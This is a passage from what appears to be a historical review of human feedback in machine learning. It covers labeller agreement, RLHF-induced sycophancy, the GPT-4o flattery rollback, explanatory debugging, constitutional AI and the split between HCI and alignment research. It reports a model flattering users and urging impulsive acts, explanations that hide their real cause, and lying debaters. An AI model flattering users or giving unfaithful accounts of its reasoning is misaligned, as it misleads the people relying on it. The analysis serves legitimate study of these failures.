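Labelling projects usually check workers' accuracy by mixing a few questions with trusted answers into everyone's work and giving some questions to several workers. Scale AI used a version of this method in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used most of it. Bai and colleagues found that it did not suit open-ended conversation. Workers who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because choosing between two good replies was harder, so the method would have penalised some of the best workers.

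Crowdsourcing researchers also combine several answers to the same question. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer from three labellers matched a researcher's 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller's answer. They still bought only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more summaries. Ouyang and colleagues also bought only one label for most comparisons, to save money.

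That increase implies that at least some of the disagreement about summaries was error that voting could correct. If everyone agreed about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, extra votes would add nothing. Suppose instead that every pair has a better summary, and each person, researcher or labeller, independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three agrees with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed figure.

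Voting is less suitable when labellers differ in taste. If 70% of people prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones, a reward model trained on single labels scores blunt answers 0.85 higher. Majority votes of three labellers favour bluntness 78% of the time, which raises the gap to 1.29 although nobody's taste has changed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work, including a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty, showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or differing values. It also cites 2021 research showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. Such disagreement is common in preference data. In one set of 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged four times, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classed about 39% as showing diverging preferences.

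Another established technique estimates how reliable each worker is. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to do this for doctors from their disagreements, without knowing who was right. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) observed that most RLHF methods still treated feedback from many people as if it came from one person, and borrowed a crowdsourcing method to combine labellers of unknown reliability. Stiennon and colleagues had partly done this by working out how confident each labeller had to be before their answers could be trusted, but used the result only to choose between reward models.

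Removing unreliable workers may not help. Stiennon and colleagues found no benefit from leaving out labellers with poor agreement. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed people whose answers were highly inconsistent, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The results are compatible because a summary has to match a post, whereas people asked about harm may be making up an opinion on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

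Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that paying online workers more increased the amount of work they did but not its quality. Bai and colleagues found from experience that the form of payment matters too. Mechanical Turk, whose workers supplied at least 80% of the data, paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Upwork allowed hourly pay, which made it easier to encourage high-quality conversations.

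### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Careful hiring does not remove the biases that labellers share. To measure a preference for length, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6%. Across all the edits, the two rates were almost equal, so the reward model had a stronger bias towards length than the people it learned from. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model's advantage over one that only imitated people shrank by about a third.

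There is less evidence on confidence. Anthropic's reward model chose correctly on 86% of a set of test pairs, but in each of its three most confident mistakes it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly favoured an explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

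Researchers have studied agreeable answers the most. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had released from the 2022 project. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight *w*:

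Pr(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₂₃*d*₂₃)),

where each *d* records how the two answers differ on one feature. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The analysis also found a reward for truthfulness.

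These two preferences can conflict. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.2 and truthfulness 0.3. In 52% of comparisons, labellers would then prefer a true answer that contradicts the user to a false one that agrees. If they can't tell which answer is true, only agreement affects their choice, and they would prefer the false answer 55% of the time. The dead links suggest that labellers often don't check even when they could.

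Reinforcement learning can turn such a small preference into a strong habit. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/β),

where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to flatter or to be candid, and flattery earns 0.2 more reward. If β is 0.1, the odds of flattery are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, so the model flatters 88% of the time. A 55% preference among labellers has become an 88% habit. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, but a weaker penalty makes the effect larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the reward, the optimisation or their interaction was responsible. In this example it is the interaction.

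Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs to hear something else. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) therefore graded answers in Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets according to whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human comparisons thus push a model to agree only in certain subjects and situations, and how strongly they do so depends partly on how the researchers collected the comparisons.

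### Four days of GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI was training ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. It also changed how the system used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change had looked beneficial separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

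For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.06 higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.08 higher, and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI did not publish the real proportions.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small share of users. The evaluations looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some staff said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the staff's unease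 and launched the model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

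OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on Tuesday and attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A person who asks about quitting a job may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good. In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

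### Would earlier research have predicted it?

The positive bias that Thomaz and colleagues found in robot teaching would not have been enough to favour flattery, since equal generosity to every answer gives flattery no advantage. The 2023 study was more relevant because it showed that agreeing with the user could increase approval of an answer independently of its other qualities. ChatGPT's users were also judging answers addressed to them, whereas an InstructGPT contractor who read a flattering reply to a customer was not the person being flattered.

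The failure in testing was the most predictable part. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same group of people who trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit their habits. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings, among other measures, to judge it in user trials, where a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

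Cobot's designers had also avoided part of the problem 25 years earlier by having it learn a separate policy for each user. ChatGPT had one default personality for 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. But even with separate policies, users who rewarded flattery would have received more of it.

Nobody could have predicted from this research how sycophantic the update would be, because that depended on the weights of the reward signals and on the combined effect of several changes, which OpenAI itself had not foreseen. The research also gave no way to predict how many people would ask ChatGPT for advice on their most personal decisions, which OpenAI said had been much less common even a year before.

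It would make more sense to ask users some weeks later whether the advice had helped than to hand judgement back to paid professionals, who can only guess what a user wanted.

### How much still depends on human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Developers don't need them for tasks that a program can check, and models also do some of the judging. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model compares answers using written principles. Even the example answers that OpenAI used to start training in 2025 came partly from existing models. OpenAI did not say how much weight each source had, so it is uncertain how much of the training signal still comes from people.

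Dependence on human judgment is probably greatest for tone, personal advice and other matters where no program can check the answer. AI judges don't remove it entirely, because people write the judges' principles and may have trained the judges on human comparisons, and the judges can pass on the same biases. In the trials before the GPT-4o launch, users' approval also helped decide which model OpenAI released, however that model had been trained.

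The labs *inherited* most of their routine for checking labellers. They used test questions, overlapping assignments and paid training, which they credited to Scale AI or described as normal practice, with little reference to research. The effects of task-based pay were *found again*, as was a problem with rating scales that Takagi had described in 2001. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, and found that labellers' scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

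The four projects *neglected* research on disagreement. They measured disagreement carefully, but then trained a single reward model, mostly on one opinion per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that a minority group's opinion should sometimes count for more when a text concerns that group. With GPT-4o, OpenAI *neglected* published warnings about relying on approval, even though its own staff had raised the risk. It had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the launch.

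## Teaching with explanations, features and written principles

OpenAI could not tell from a thumbs-up whether a user valued GPT-4o's advice or just enjoyed its praise. From 2007, a group of HCI researchers built software that let people say what was wrong with its reasoning and could use their corrections. Alignment researchers later used language too, through critiques, rubrics and constitutions.

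### Comments on a printed email

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues asked what people would tell a classifier if nothing restricted them. They printed an Enron employee's emails. Each sheet showed the folder a classifier had chosen and an explanation, which was a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. Thirteen students with no computer science background wrote on the sheets, moved them around and thought aloud.

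Stumpf and colleagues sorted about 500 of the students' remarks, including praise and confusion. From the criticisms and suggestions, they identified 331 proposed changes. Just over half (53%) were about which features, mainly words, the classifier should use, and 12% were about how much weight to give them. One student noted that "resume" might have nothing to do with jobs. The same student said a message belonged in the company news folder because it came from the chairman, but the classifier had no information about anyone's job. The researchers estimated that existing methods could incorporate about half of the suggestions.

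The students were useful but fallible teachers. They disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the emails. Judging by where the original owner had filed the messages, the students were right on about 22% of all the emails and wrong on about 6%.

Some of the explanations misled the people who read them. The program used every word in a message to classify it, but the explanation highlighted only the most heavily weighted words that the message shared with a similar email. One student complained that the program had relied on the single word "points". If the program had acted on this complaint, it would have changed the classifier, although the fault was in the explanation.

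A year later, in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let students add, remove and strengthen keywords in a working email program. The changes made the classifier more accurate than a baseline for 60% of the 30 students whose records survived. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 54% gain to a 46% loss. The baseline was demanding because it had learned from the original owners' filing decisions, with which the students often disagreed.

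### Explanatory debugging

In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed a regular exchange in which the program explains how it reached a decision, the person corrects whatever is wrong in the explanation, and the program changes its reasoning to match. They called this debugging because the person is repairing a program, though one that a machine has learned. A spam filter's engineers, for example, can't repair every customer's copy, and only the customer knows what it should have done.

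For the exchange to work, the explanation has to describe the real calculation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, asked for explanations that are sound (everything in them is true) and complete (they leave out nothing important), without overwhelming the user. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders with naive Bayes, a method that multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words in each folder. The probability of a word in a folder is

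(*F* + *v*) / (total *F* + total *v*),

where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages, and the totals cover all the words the classifier knows. The *v* stands for virtual occurrences, normally one per word, which prevent a word that has never appeared in a folder from having a probability of zero. EluciDebug shows each word's probability as a bar. When the user drags the bar up, the program increases *v*.

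Suppose a classifier sorts emails into Project and Sports folders using five words, which occur a total of 20 times in each folder. "Goal" occurs once in Project and nine times in Sports, and "deadline" occurs seven times in Project and once in Sports. A new email reads "Our goal is to meet the deadline". For Sports, the probabilities of "goal" and "deadline" are 10/25 = 0.40 and 2/25 = 0.08, which multiply to 0.032. For Project, they are 0.08 and 0.32, which multiply to 0.0256, so the classifier labels the email Sports.

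The user can file the email in Project, which adds one real occurrence of each word, or drag up the Project bar for "goal" to add five virtual occurrences. The table leaves out folder sizes, which EluciDebug also takes into account.

| What the user does | "Goal" in Project | "Deadline" in Project | Product | Probability of Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.026 | 44% |
| Files the email in Project | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.037 | 54% |
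| Drags up "goal" | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.062 | 66% |

Filing the email strengthens both words, although "deadline" didn't cause the mistake. Dragging the bar corrects the word that did, but it also affects other emails. For a match report in which "goal" is the only word the classifier knows, the probability of belonging in Sports falls from 83% to 63%. If the user had added 15 virtual occurrences instead of five, the classifier would have moved the match report to Project.

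### Which word, and what else will change?

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) tested an earlier version with 11 pairs of students, who were troubled by similar side effects. Users could ask the program questions such as "Why won't this message be filed in Systems?" and then drag the bars in its answer. If the program treated "please" as equally typical of job applications and messages about computer systems, the user could lower the word's bar for one of them. The program immediately re-sorted the inbox and marked in red every message whose folder had changed.

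In 40 minutes, the average pair of students ran into 29 obstacles and filed 16 messages. Choosing which of about 6,000 words to change accounted for 40% of the obstacles. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" but rejected each because it might belong in another folder. Another 28% of the obstacles involved working out how a change had affected the program's other predictions, or why it had not. The students most often wanted concrete advice on which word to change and by how much. The study was designed to find problems and had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the bars helped overall.

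The 2015 experiment did have a comparison group. EluciDebug initially used only the ten most informative words, but users could add others and undo as many changes as they liked. Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes teaching it to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people could see and edit the explanations, while 37 could only label messages. The accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

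| Average result | Labels only | Explanations and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit explanations built better classifiers from about a quarter as many labels. They also scored 52% higher on understanding the program, mostly because they knew that it also used words with no obvious connection to either sport. Few people in either group realised that the size of a folder affected the prediction, even though EluciDebug showed this in a chart.

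The third row shows the opposite result. After the sessions, the researchers retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, and the classifiers from people who had only labelled performed better. Those people had supplied nearly four times as many labels, and after equal numbers of actions they never did better than the other group. Editing reasons is therefore most useful when labels are scarce or the person needs precise control. The result also shows a drawback of readable explanations, since a list short enough for a person to check left out information that the classifier could have used.

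### Two meanings of machine teaching

In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to make this kind of teaching a discipline of its own. They defined machine teaching research as work that makes the teacher more productive, rather than improving the learner, as machine learning research does. Building a model at Microsoft could involve one person who wrote labelling guidelines, contractors who labelled 50,000 examples, a machine learning expert and several engineers. Each round took weeks, and if the guidelines were wrong, everyone started again.

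Simard and colleagues compared teaching to programming. A teacher expresses knowledge through labels, features and constraints, such as the rule that a postcode comes after the name of a state. The learning algorithm, like a compiler, turns that knowledge into a working model, and the teacher doesn't need to understand how. The group asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris in a month, and the engineers were confident that they could. The group also asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in that time, and most were much less sure. Simard and colleagues attributed the difference to programmers' habit of breaking a problem into parts that they can test separately.

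They wanted teachers to be able to do the same with a concept. Someone teaching "gardening" could label botanical gardens as a separate part of the concept, and later remove that whole part with one decision. Structured labelling handles concept evolution in much the same way. The paper mostly argues for the discipline from examples like these and from experience at Microsoft, and does little to test it.

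Machine teaching is also the name of a mathematical theory, which Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, set out. In this theory, the teacher already knows the exact model that the learner should end up with, and looks for the cheapest training set that will produce it:

minimise [error of the trained model + η × cost of the training set],

where the trained model is whatever the learner's algorithm produces from that set, and η sets how much the cost matters. To find the line between dark and light among 1,000 photographs, active learning needed about ten labels. A teacher who already knows where the line is needs only two, one just on each side.

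The best examples depend on the learner, and they need not be true. Suppose a teacher wants to teach *y* = 2*x* to a program that uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero. From a single example, the program estimates the slope as *xy* / (*x*² + λ). If λ is 0.5, it learns a slope of 1.33 from the correct example *x* = 1, *y* = 2, but a slope of exactly 2 from the false example *x* = 1, *y* = 3. Attacks on training data also count as teaching in this theory, because an attacker who slips misleading emails into a spam filter's training data is also choosing examples to produce the model he wants.

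Both kinds of machine teaching involve choosing good training material, but the theory leaves out the difficulties that interested Simard and colleagues, because it assumes a teacher who has a fixed target and usually knows the student's algorithm. The shared name has caused some confusion. *Know Thy Student* (2022) defines machine teaching as the search for an optimal training set and cites Simard's paper alongside Zhu's work, although Simard and colleagues defined it as research into making teachers more productive.

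### Critiques, rubrics and constitutions

Labellers for large language models can now comment on outputs as well as choose between them. In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues had people write comments on what was wrong with a model's summaries. They then used a language model to write several revisions based on each comment, and trained a model on the revision that best matched the comment. With about 100 comments, a version of GPT-3 reached roughly human level at summarising. Written comments are one of the richer kinds of feedback that Metz and colleagues later wanted, and would have let InstructGPT's contractors point out a fact that every answer had missed.

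Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in the same year, replaced many such comments with 16 short written principles. The researchers gave a model harmful requests, told it to criticise and rewrite its answers according to one of the principles, and trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used a principle to choose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The final model therefore learned the principles partly through ordinary preference comparisons, which did not include the reasons for the choices.

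Anthropic's researchers also tested whether having a model write a criticism of its answer before rewriting it made the result less harmful. It did for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but this result gives some reason to doubt that they did.

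A rubric is a list of criteria for one question or one kind of question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such lists to train models on medical and scientific questions, with another model judging which criteria an answer met. One way of calculating the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose someone asks how to get a refund for a cancelled train. The rubric gives 5 points for saying who pays, 3 for the deadline and 2 for being brief. A short answer that says who pays but leaves out the deadline earns 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. If every answer the model produces leaves out the deadline, they all lose the same 0.3, and an algorithm that rewards answers for beating the average learns nothing about deadlines. Once an answer happens to include the deadline, it scores higher and the algorithm can reinforce it. The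 rubric records what a good answer contains, but the model receives only a number. A comment or demonstration can supply the missing fact directly.

Anthropic's earlier constitution for its model, Claude, was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous situations. For example, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic hopes that Claude will apply such reasons to cases that no rule covers. Here people explain their reasons to the program, whereas in EluciDebug the program explained itself so that a person could correct it.

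### ConstitutionMaker

Petridis and colleagues at Google brought the two traditions together in *ConstitutionMaker* (2023). A user talks to a chatbot and praises, criticises or rewrites an answer. The tool turns this feedback into a general principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. If the user complains that a travel assistant suggested a museum without asking about their interests, the principle might be to ask about interests before making suggestions.

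The researchers compared ConstitutionMaker with a version in which people wrote the principles themselves. The 14 participants found it easier and less mentally demanding to turn their reactions into principles with ConstitutionMaker, and felt that their principles guided the chatbot better. These results are mainly participants' own impressions, so they are stronger evidence that the tool is easy to use than that it produces better chatbots.

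ConstitutionMaker uses the idea of a constitution from alignment but lets the chatbot's user write it. Petridis and colleagues presented it at the same conference on intelligent user interfaces where Stumpf and Kulesza had presented their email programs. Like those programs, it responds quickly to the user, whereas a principle used in training takes effect only after the developer retrains the model. Lee and Kahng criticise constitutions for this reason, saying they tend to stay fixed while new edge cases keep appearing.

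### Whether the stated reason is the real one

EluciDebug's bars were part of its calculation, so if the program showed that "goal" had pushed an email towards Sports, a user could check the arithmetic or lower the bar and see the effect. A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe the process that produced the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. A person who corrected such an explanation would make the same mistake as the student who complained about "points", but would have no list of weights to reveal it.

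Researchers can change some of a language model's internal workings directly. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. This resembles dragging a bar in EluciDebug, but choosing what to adjust would probably be harder. The researchers had extracted millions of such patterns, and Kulesza's students had struggled to choose among 6,000 ordinary words.

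People can still check what a model does. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) use the term "process alignment" for giving users some view of, and control over, how an AI system carries out a task. In their example, a coding assistant describes the libraries and coding style it will use before it writes a program. The user can change the plan and later compare it with the finished code, without needing to know why the assistant proposed it.

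Developers could test a constitution's explanations in a similar way, by finding cases where a rule and the reason for it call for different responses. Suppose a model is taught not to recommend particular investments, on the grounds that it doesn't know the user's circumstances. If it gives more specific advice when a user describes those circumstances in detail, the reason has probably influenced it. If it refuses in the same way, it may have learned only the rule. This test doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasoning.

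### Found again, with a part missing

Alignment researchers rediscovered that people can teach more with reasons than with choices alone. Constitutional AI grew out of work on language models, and the 2022 paper cites none of Stumpf, Kulesza and Simard. The earlier algorithms were of little use for this work because they depended on a person adjusting individual words. HCI researchers have continued the earlier work, and Lee and Kahng explicitly place their system in the tradition of explanatory debugging.

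Ordinary users could edit a model's actual reasons when the model was naive Bayes with a few dozen words, but they cannot do so with a large language model. The obstacles that Kulesza's students met still apply to revising a constitution, which also requires deciding which sentence to change and finding out what else the change affects. The students could see the affected emails turn red within moments, while someone revising a constitution has to retrain the model and then think of the right questions to ask it.

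## Why the two fields stayed apart

Anthropic's researchers may have left the work of Stumpf, Kulesza and Simard out of their paper on constitutional AI because they had not heard of it, saw no use for it, or had no reason to look for it. Each possibility fits a different explanation of why the two fields stayed apart, and one of those explanations is older than RLHF.

### Grudin's history

In *AI and HCI* (2009), Jonathan Grudin asked why two fields that both studied computing and intelligent behaviour had so little contact. He was an HCI researcher who had worked in AI groups at Wang Laboratories, MIT and Microsoft.

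He thought the fields had different goals and therefore different timetables. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, and their main sponsors were governments, which could wait. The HCI researchers who met at CHI worked with companies that wanted better products soon. AI needed expensive mainframes and workstations, while CHI concentrated on machines that many people could afford. The fields also disagreed about evidence. Many of AI's founders were mathematicians, who liked theorem proving, chess and other problems with exact rules. HCI researchers believed that no formal rules could settle the design of a complex interface, so they always had to test it on people.

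Grudin also argued that the fields competed for money and students, so that HCI did well when AI did badly. After early hopes for AI faded around 1960, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Labs looked for new uses for two huge computers. A graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, used them to build Sketchpad, which had the first graphical user interface. During AI's slump from the mid-1970s, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM and Bell Labs. In the next slump, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from more than 4,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments were hiring HCI faculty.

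There is little evidence for this rivalry. Grudin's timeline has only three high points for HCI, and funding did not always shift as the theory predicts. During the AI boom of the 1980s, MCC, a consortium set up for AI research, hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, although it rejected some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. In the AI slump that followed, the US National Science Foundation moved much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI.

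Grudin expected the separation to end because ordinary computers could now run machine learning. In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Lieberman urged both fields to help end it. He complained that AI researchers left the interface "until later" and that HCI researchers had a "paralyzing fear of AI failures". He also warned that the usual HCI tests could be unfair to software that learns. Such software may lose a short comparison because it needs time to learn about its user, and if it adapts to each person, its results are hard to compare across people. Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues, including Grudin, had already organised a CHI workshop on the gap, described in *Usable Artificial Intelligence* (2008).

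### Which of these forces lasted

HCI kept growing after deep learning began to take over AI research in about 2012, although Grudin's theory of rivalry predicts that it should have suffered. According to *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024), the number of papers at CHI rose almost linearly from 2005, except in the pandemic years of 2021 and 2022, and passed 1,000 in 2024. The conference's steering committee planned this expansion, so the paper count is only a rough guide to how much money and how many students the field attracted, but HCI clearly did not languish during the largest AI boom so far.

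The difference in funders had also faded. By the 2010s, companies employed many researchers in both fields, such as Simard's group at Microsoft and Christiano's co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Hardware had stopped being an obstacle by 2017, but it became one again with large language models. A university HCI group could easily have afforded the computing for the 2017 Atari experiments, so hardware can't explain why HCI researchers did not take up that work at the time. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* that CHI papers about large language models overwhelmingly studied closed ones. An outsider can test prompts on a closed model, but can't inspect its reward model or see how a new batch of comparisons changes it.

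The difference in timetables lasted into the 2020s. Alignment researchers were concerned about systems that did not exist yet, while HCI researchers mostly studied what people could already use. RLHF then became a standard way of making products, and Lambert observes that companies now use it for many goals besides the alignment aims it was invented for. The two fields' timetables have therefore moved closer together, much as Grudin expected.

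The disagreement about evidence has lasted longest. It also takes a particular form in research on human teachers.

### Noise as a problem for algorithms or for interfaces

Amershi and colleagues noticed in 2014 that machine learning researchers usually try to develop algorithms that work despite noise in people's answers, while HCI researchers try to change the interaction so that people make fewer mistakes.

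Suppose labellers choose the worse of two long answers 20% of the time. A machine learning researcher could give every pair to three labellers and take the majority vote, which would cut the error rate to about 10% for three times the price. An HCI researcher could redesign the screen to make the differences between the answers easier to see. If this halved the mistakes, it would do as much as the two extra labellers. Voting depends on the labellers making their mistakes independently. If a confident tone fools all of them, the majority will be wrong, and only a change in what they see or know will help.

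Each field also had its own way of showing that a method worked. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi compared the tasks that different groups used to test interactive RL. Game AI researchers used environments including an Atari emulator and *Street Fighter*. HCI researchers used grid worlds and a small version of Pac-Man, because experiments ran quickly and participants needed no special knowledge. An RL researcher could learn little from a grid world about whether a method would work on raw images, while an HCI researcher would have had doubts about the 2017 robot experiments in which one of the authors gave the feedback.

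Combining the two standards is difficult. As Amershi and colleagues pointed out, when an interactive system fails, the fault may lie in the interface, the algorithm or the way they work together. A benchmark with simulated answers leaves out the interface, and a user study of one program can't easily show how another algorithm would have performed with the same people.

### Many names for the same work

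Amershi and colleagues also noted that researchers in different areas were describing interactive machine learning, or parts of it, as "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" or "socially guided machine learning". They warned that the different terms made it harder to track progress and could lead to duplicate work.

Terminology on the RL side was also unsettled. Kaufmann and colleagues report that some writers use "preference-based RL" only for methods that learn behaviour directly from preferences, while others include methods that first learn a reward. "Semi-supervised RL", a 2016 term for training an agent that gets feedback on only some of its experience, has become less common.

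Vocabulary was probably not the main obstacle, because researchers left out related work even when they shared a term or already knew the findings. The Crayons paper does not cite the Waikato report, although Fails and Olsen used the report's term that year. Knox knew the 2010 studies of how people answer a learner's questions, but he and his colleagues did not mention them when they tested the wording of questions.

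Differences in vocabulary probably hid some results. Someone who searched for "concept evolution", for instance, would easily miss the work on criteria drift. But both bodies of work are in HCI, so this example does little to explain why HCI and alignment stayed apart.

### The need for cheap judgements

RL agents need so much feedback that researchers had a practical reason to reject HCI's tight loop between teacher and learner. Christiano and colleagues gave this reason for not following COACH.

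The numbers could become much larger. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of millions of short interactions with people. Ten million judgements at five seconds each would take one person about 13,900 hours, or seven years of full-time work. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,250 years of full-time work. A project on that scale can't give every labeller a personal model that responds to each answer.

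This explains why RLHF's developers gave up the tight loop, but not why they neglected research on fatigue and changing standards. Such research is more valuable when people make many judgements. Saving one second on each of ten million judgements would save nearly 2,800 hours of work, and a bias in how a screen presents answers could affect all ten million.

### Looking for help in psychology

Alignment grew out of concern about very capable future systems, and researchers who shared that concern had their own laboratories and meetings. Irving and Askell, both at OpenAI, first presented their work at a 2018 EA Global conference. They directed interested readers to OpenAI, DeepMind, a research centre at Berkeley and a small organisation called Ought.

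These researchers did take an interest in people. Irving and Askell argued that most AI safety researchers knew too little about human judgement and needed social scientists to run experiments. They focused mainly on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge can follow arguments they couldn't have thought of. Whether this works depends on how easily a skilful liar can mislead the judge.

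Language models in 2019 could not debate well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all three parts. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Both debaters drew rectangles on the image and described what was in them, truthfully or not. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that could not be a lie. The honest player usually won in informal games, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the test by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since people find it hard to invent details that quickly and an AI system might not.

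They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In the first, the judge said little, misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never realised what had gone wrong, so did not correct it. In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. The two debates were on different questions, so this is weak evidence that the change in format helped. But in the first debate, the honest debater could not tell what the judge had understood, which is the kind of problem HCI researchers study.

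Irving and Askell took their method from HCI. They called it a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, but in their version the participants would know this. Yet they did not list HCI among the fields they thought could help, which were experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law. OpenAI was serious about the proposal. Irving and Askell announced that the company was hiring full-time social scientists, and that its researchers continued to meet the organisers of a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences.

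This choice made some sense. HCI had mostly studied people who could eventually see whether a program had done what they wanted. Alignment researchers wanted to know how people judge answers they can't check, and psychologists had studied bias and persuasion for decades. But other questions on Irving and Askell's list were much closer to HCI, including which kinds of question people answer most accurately and whether training improves their judgement. Nine years earlier, Rosenthal and Dey had studied how to get more accurate answers from people.

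### HCI came late to large models

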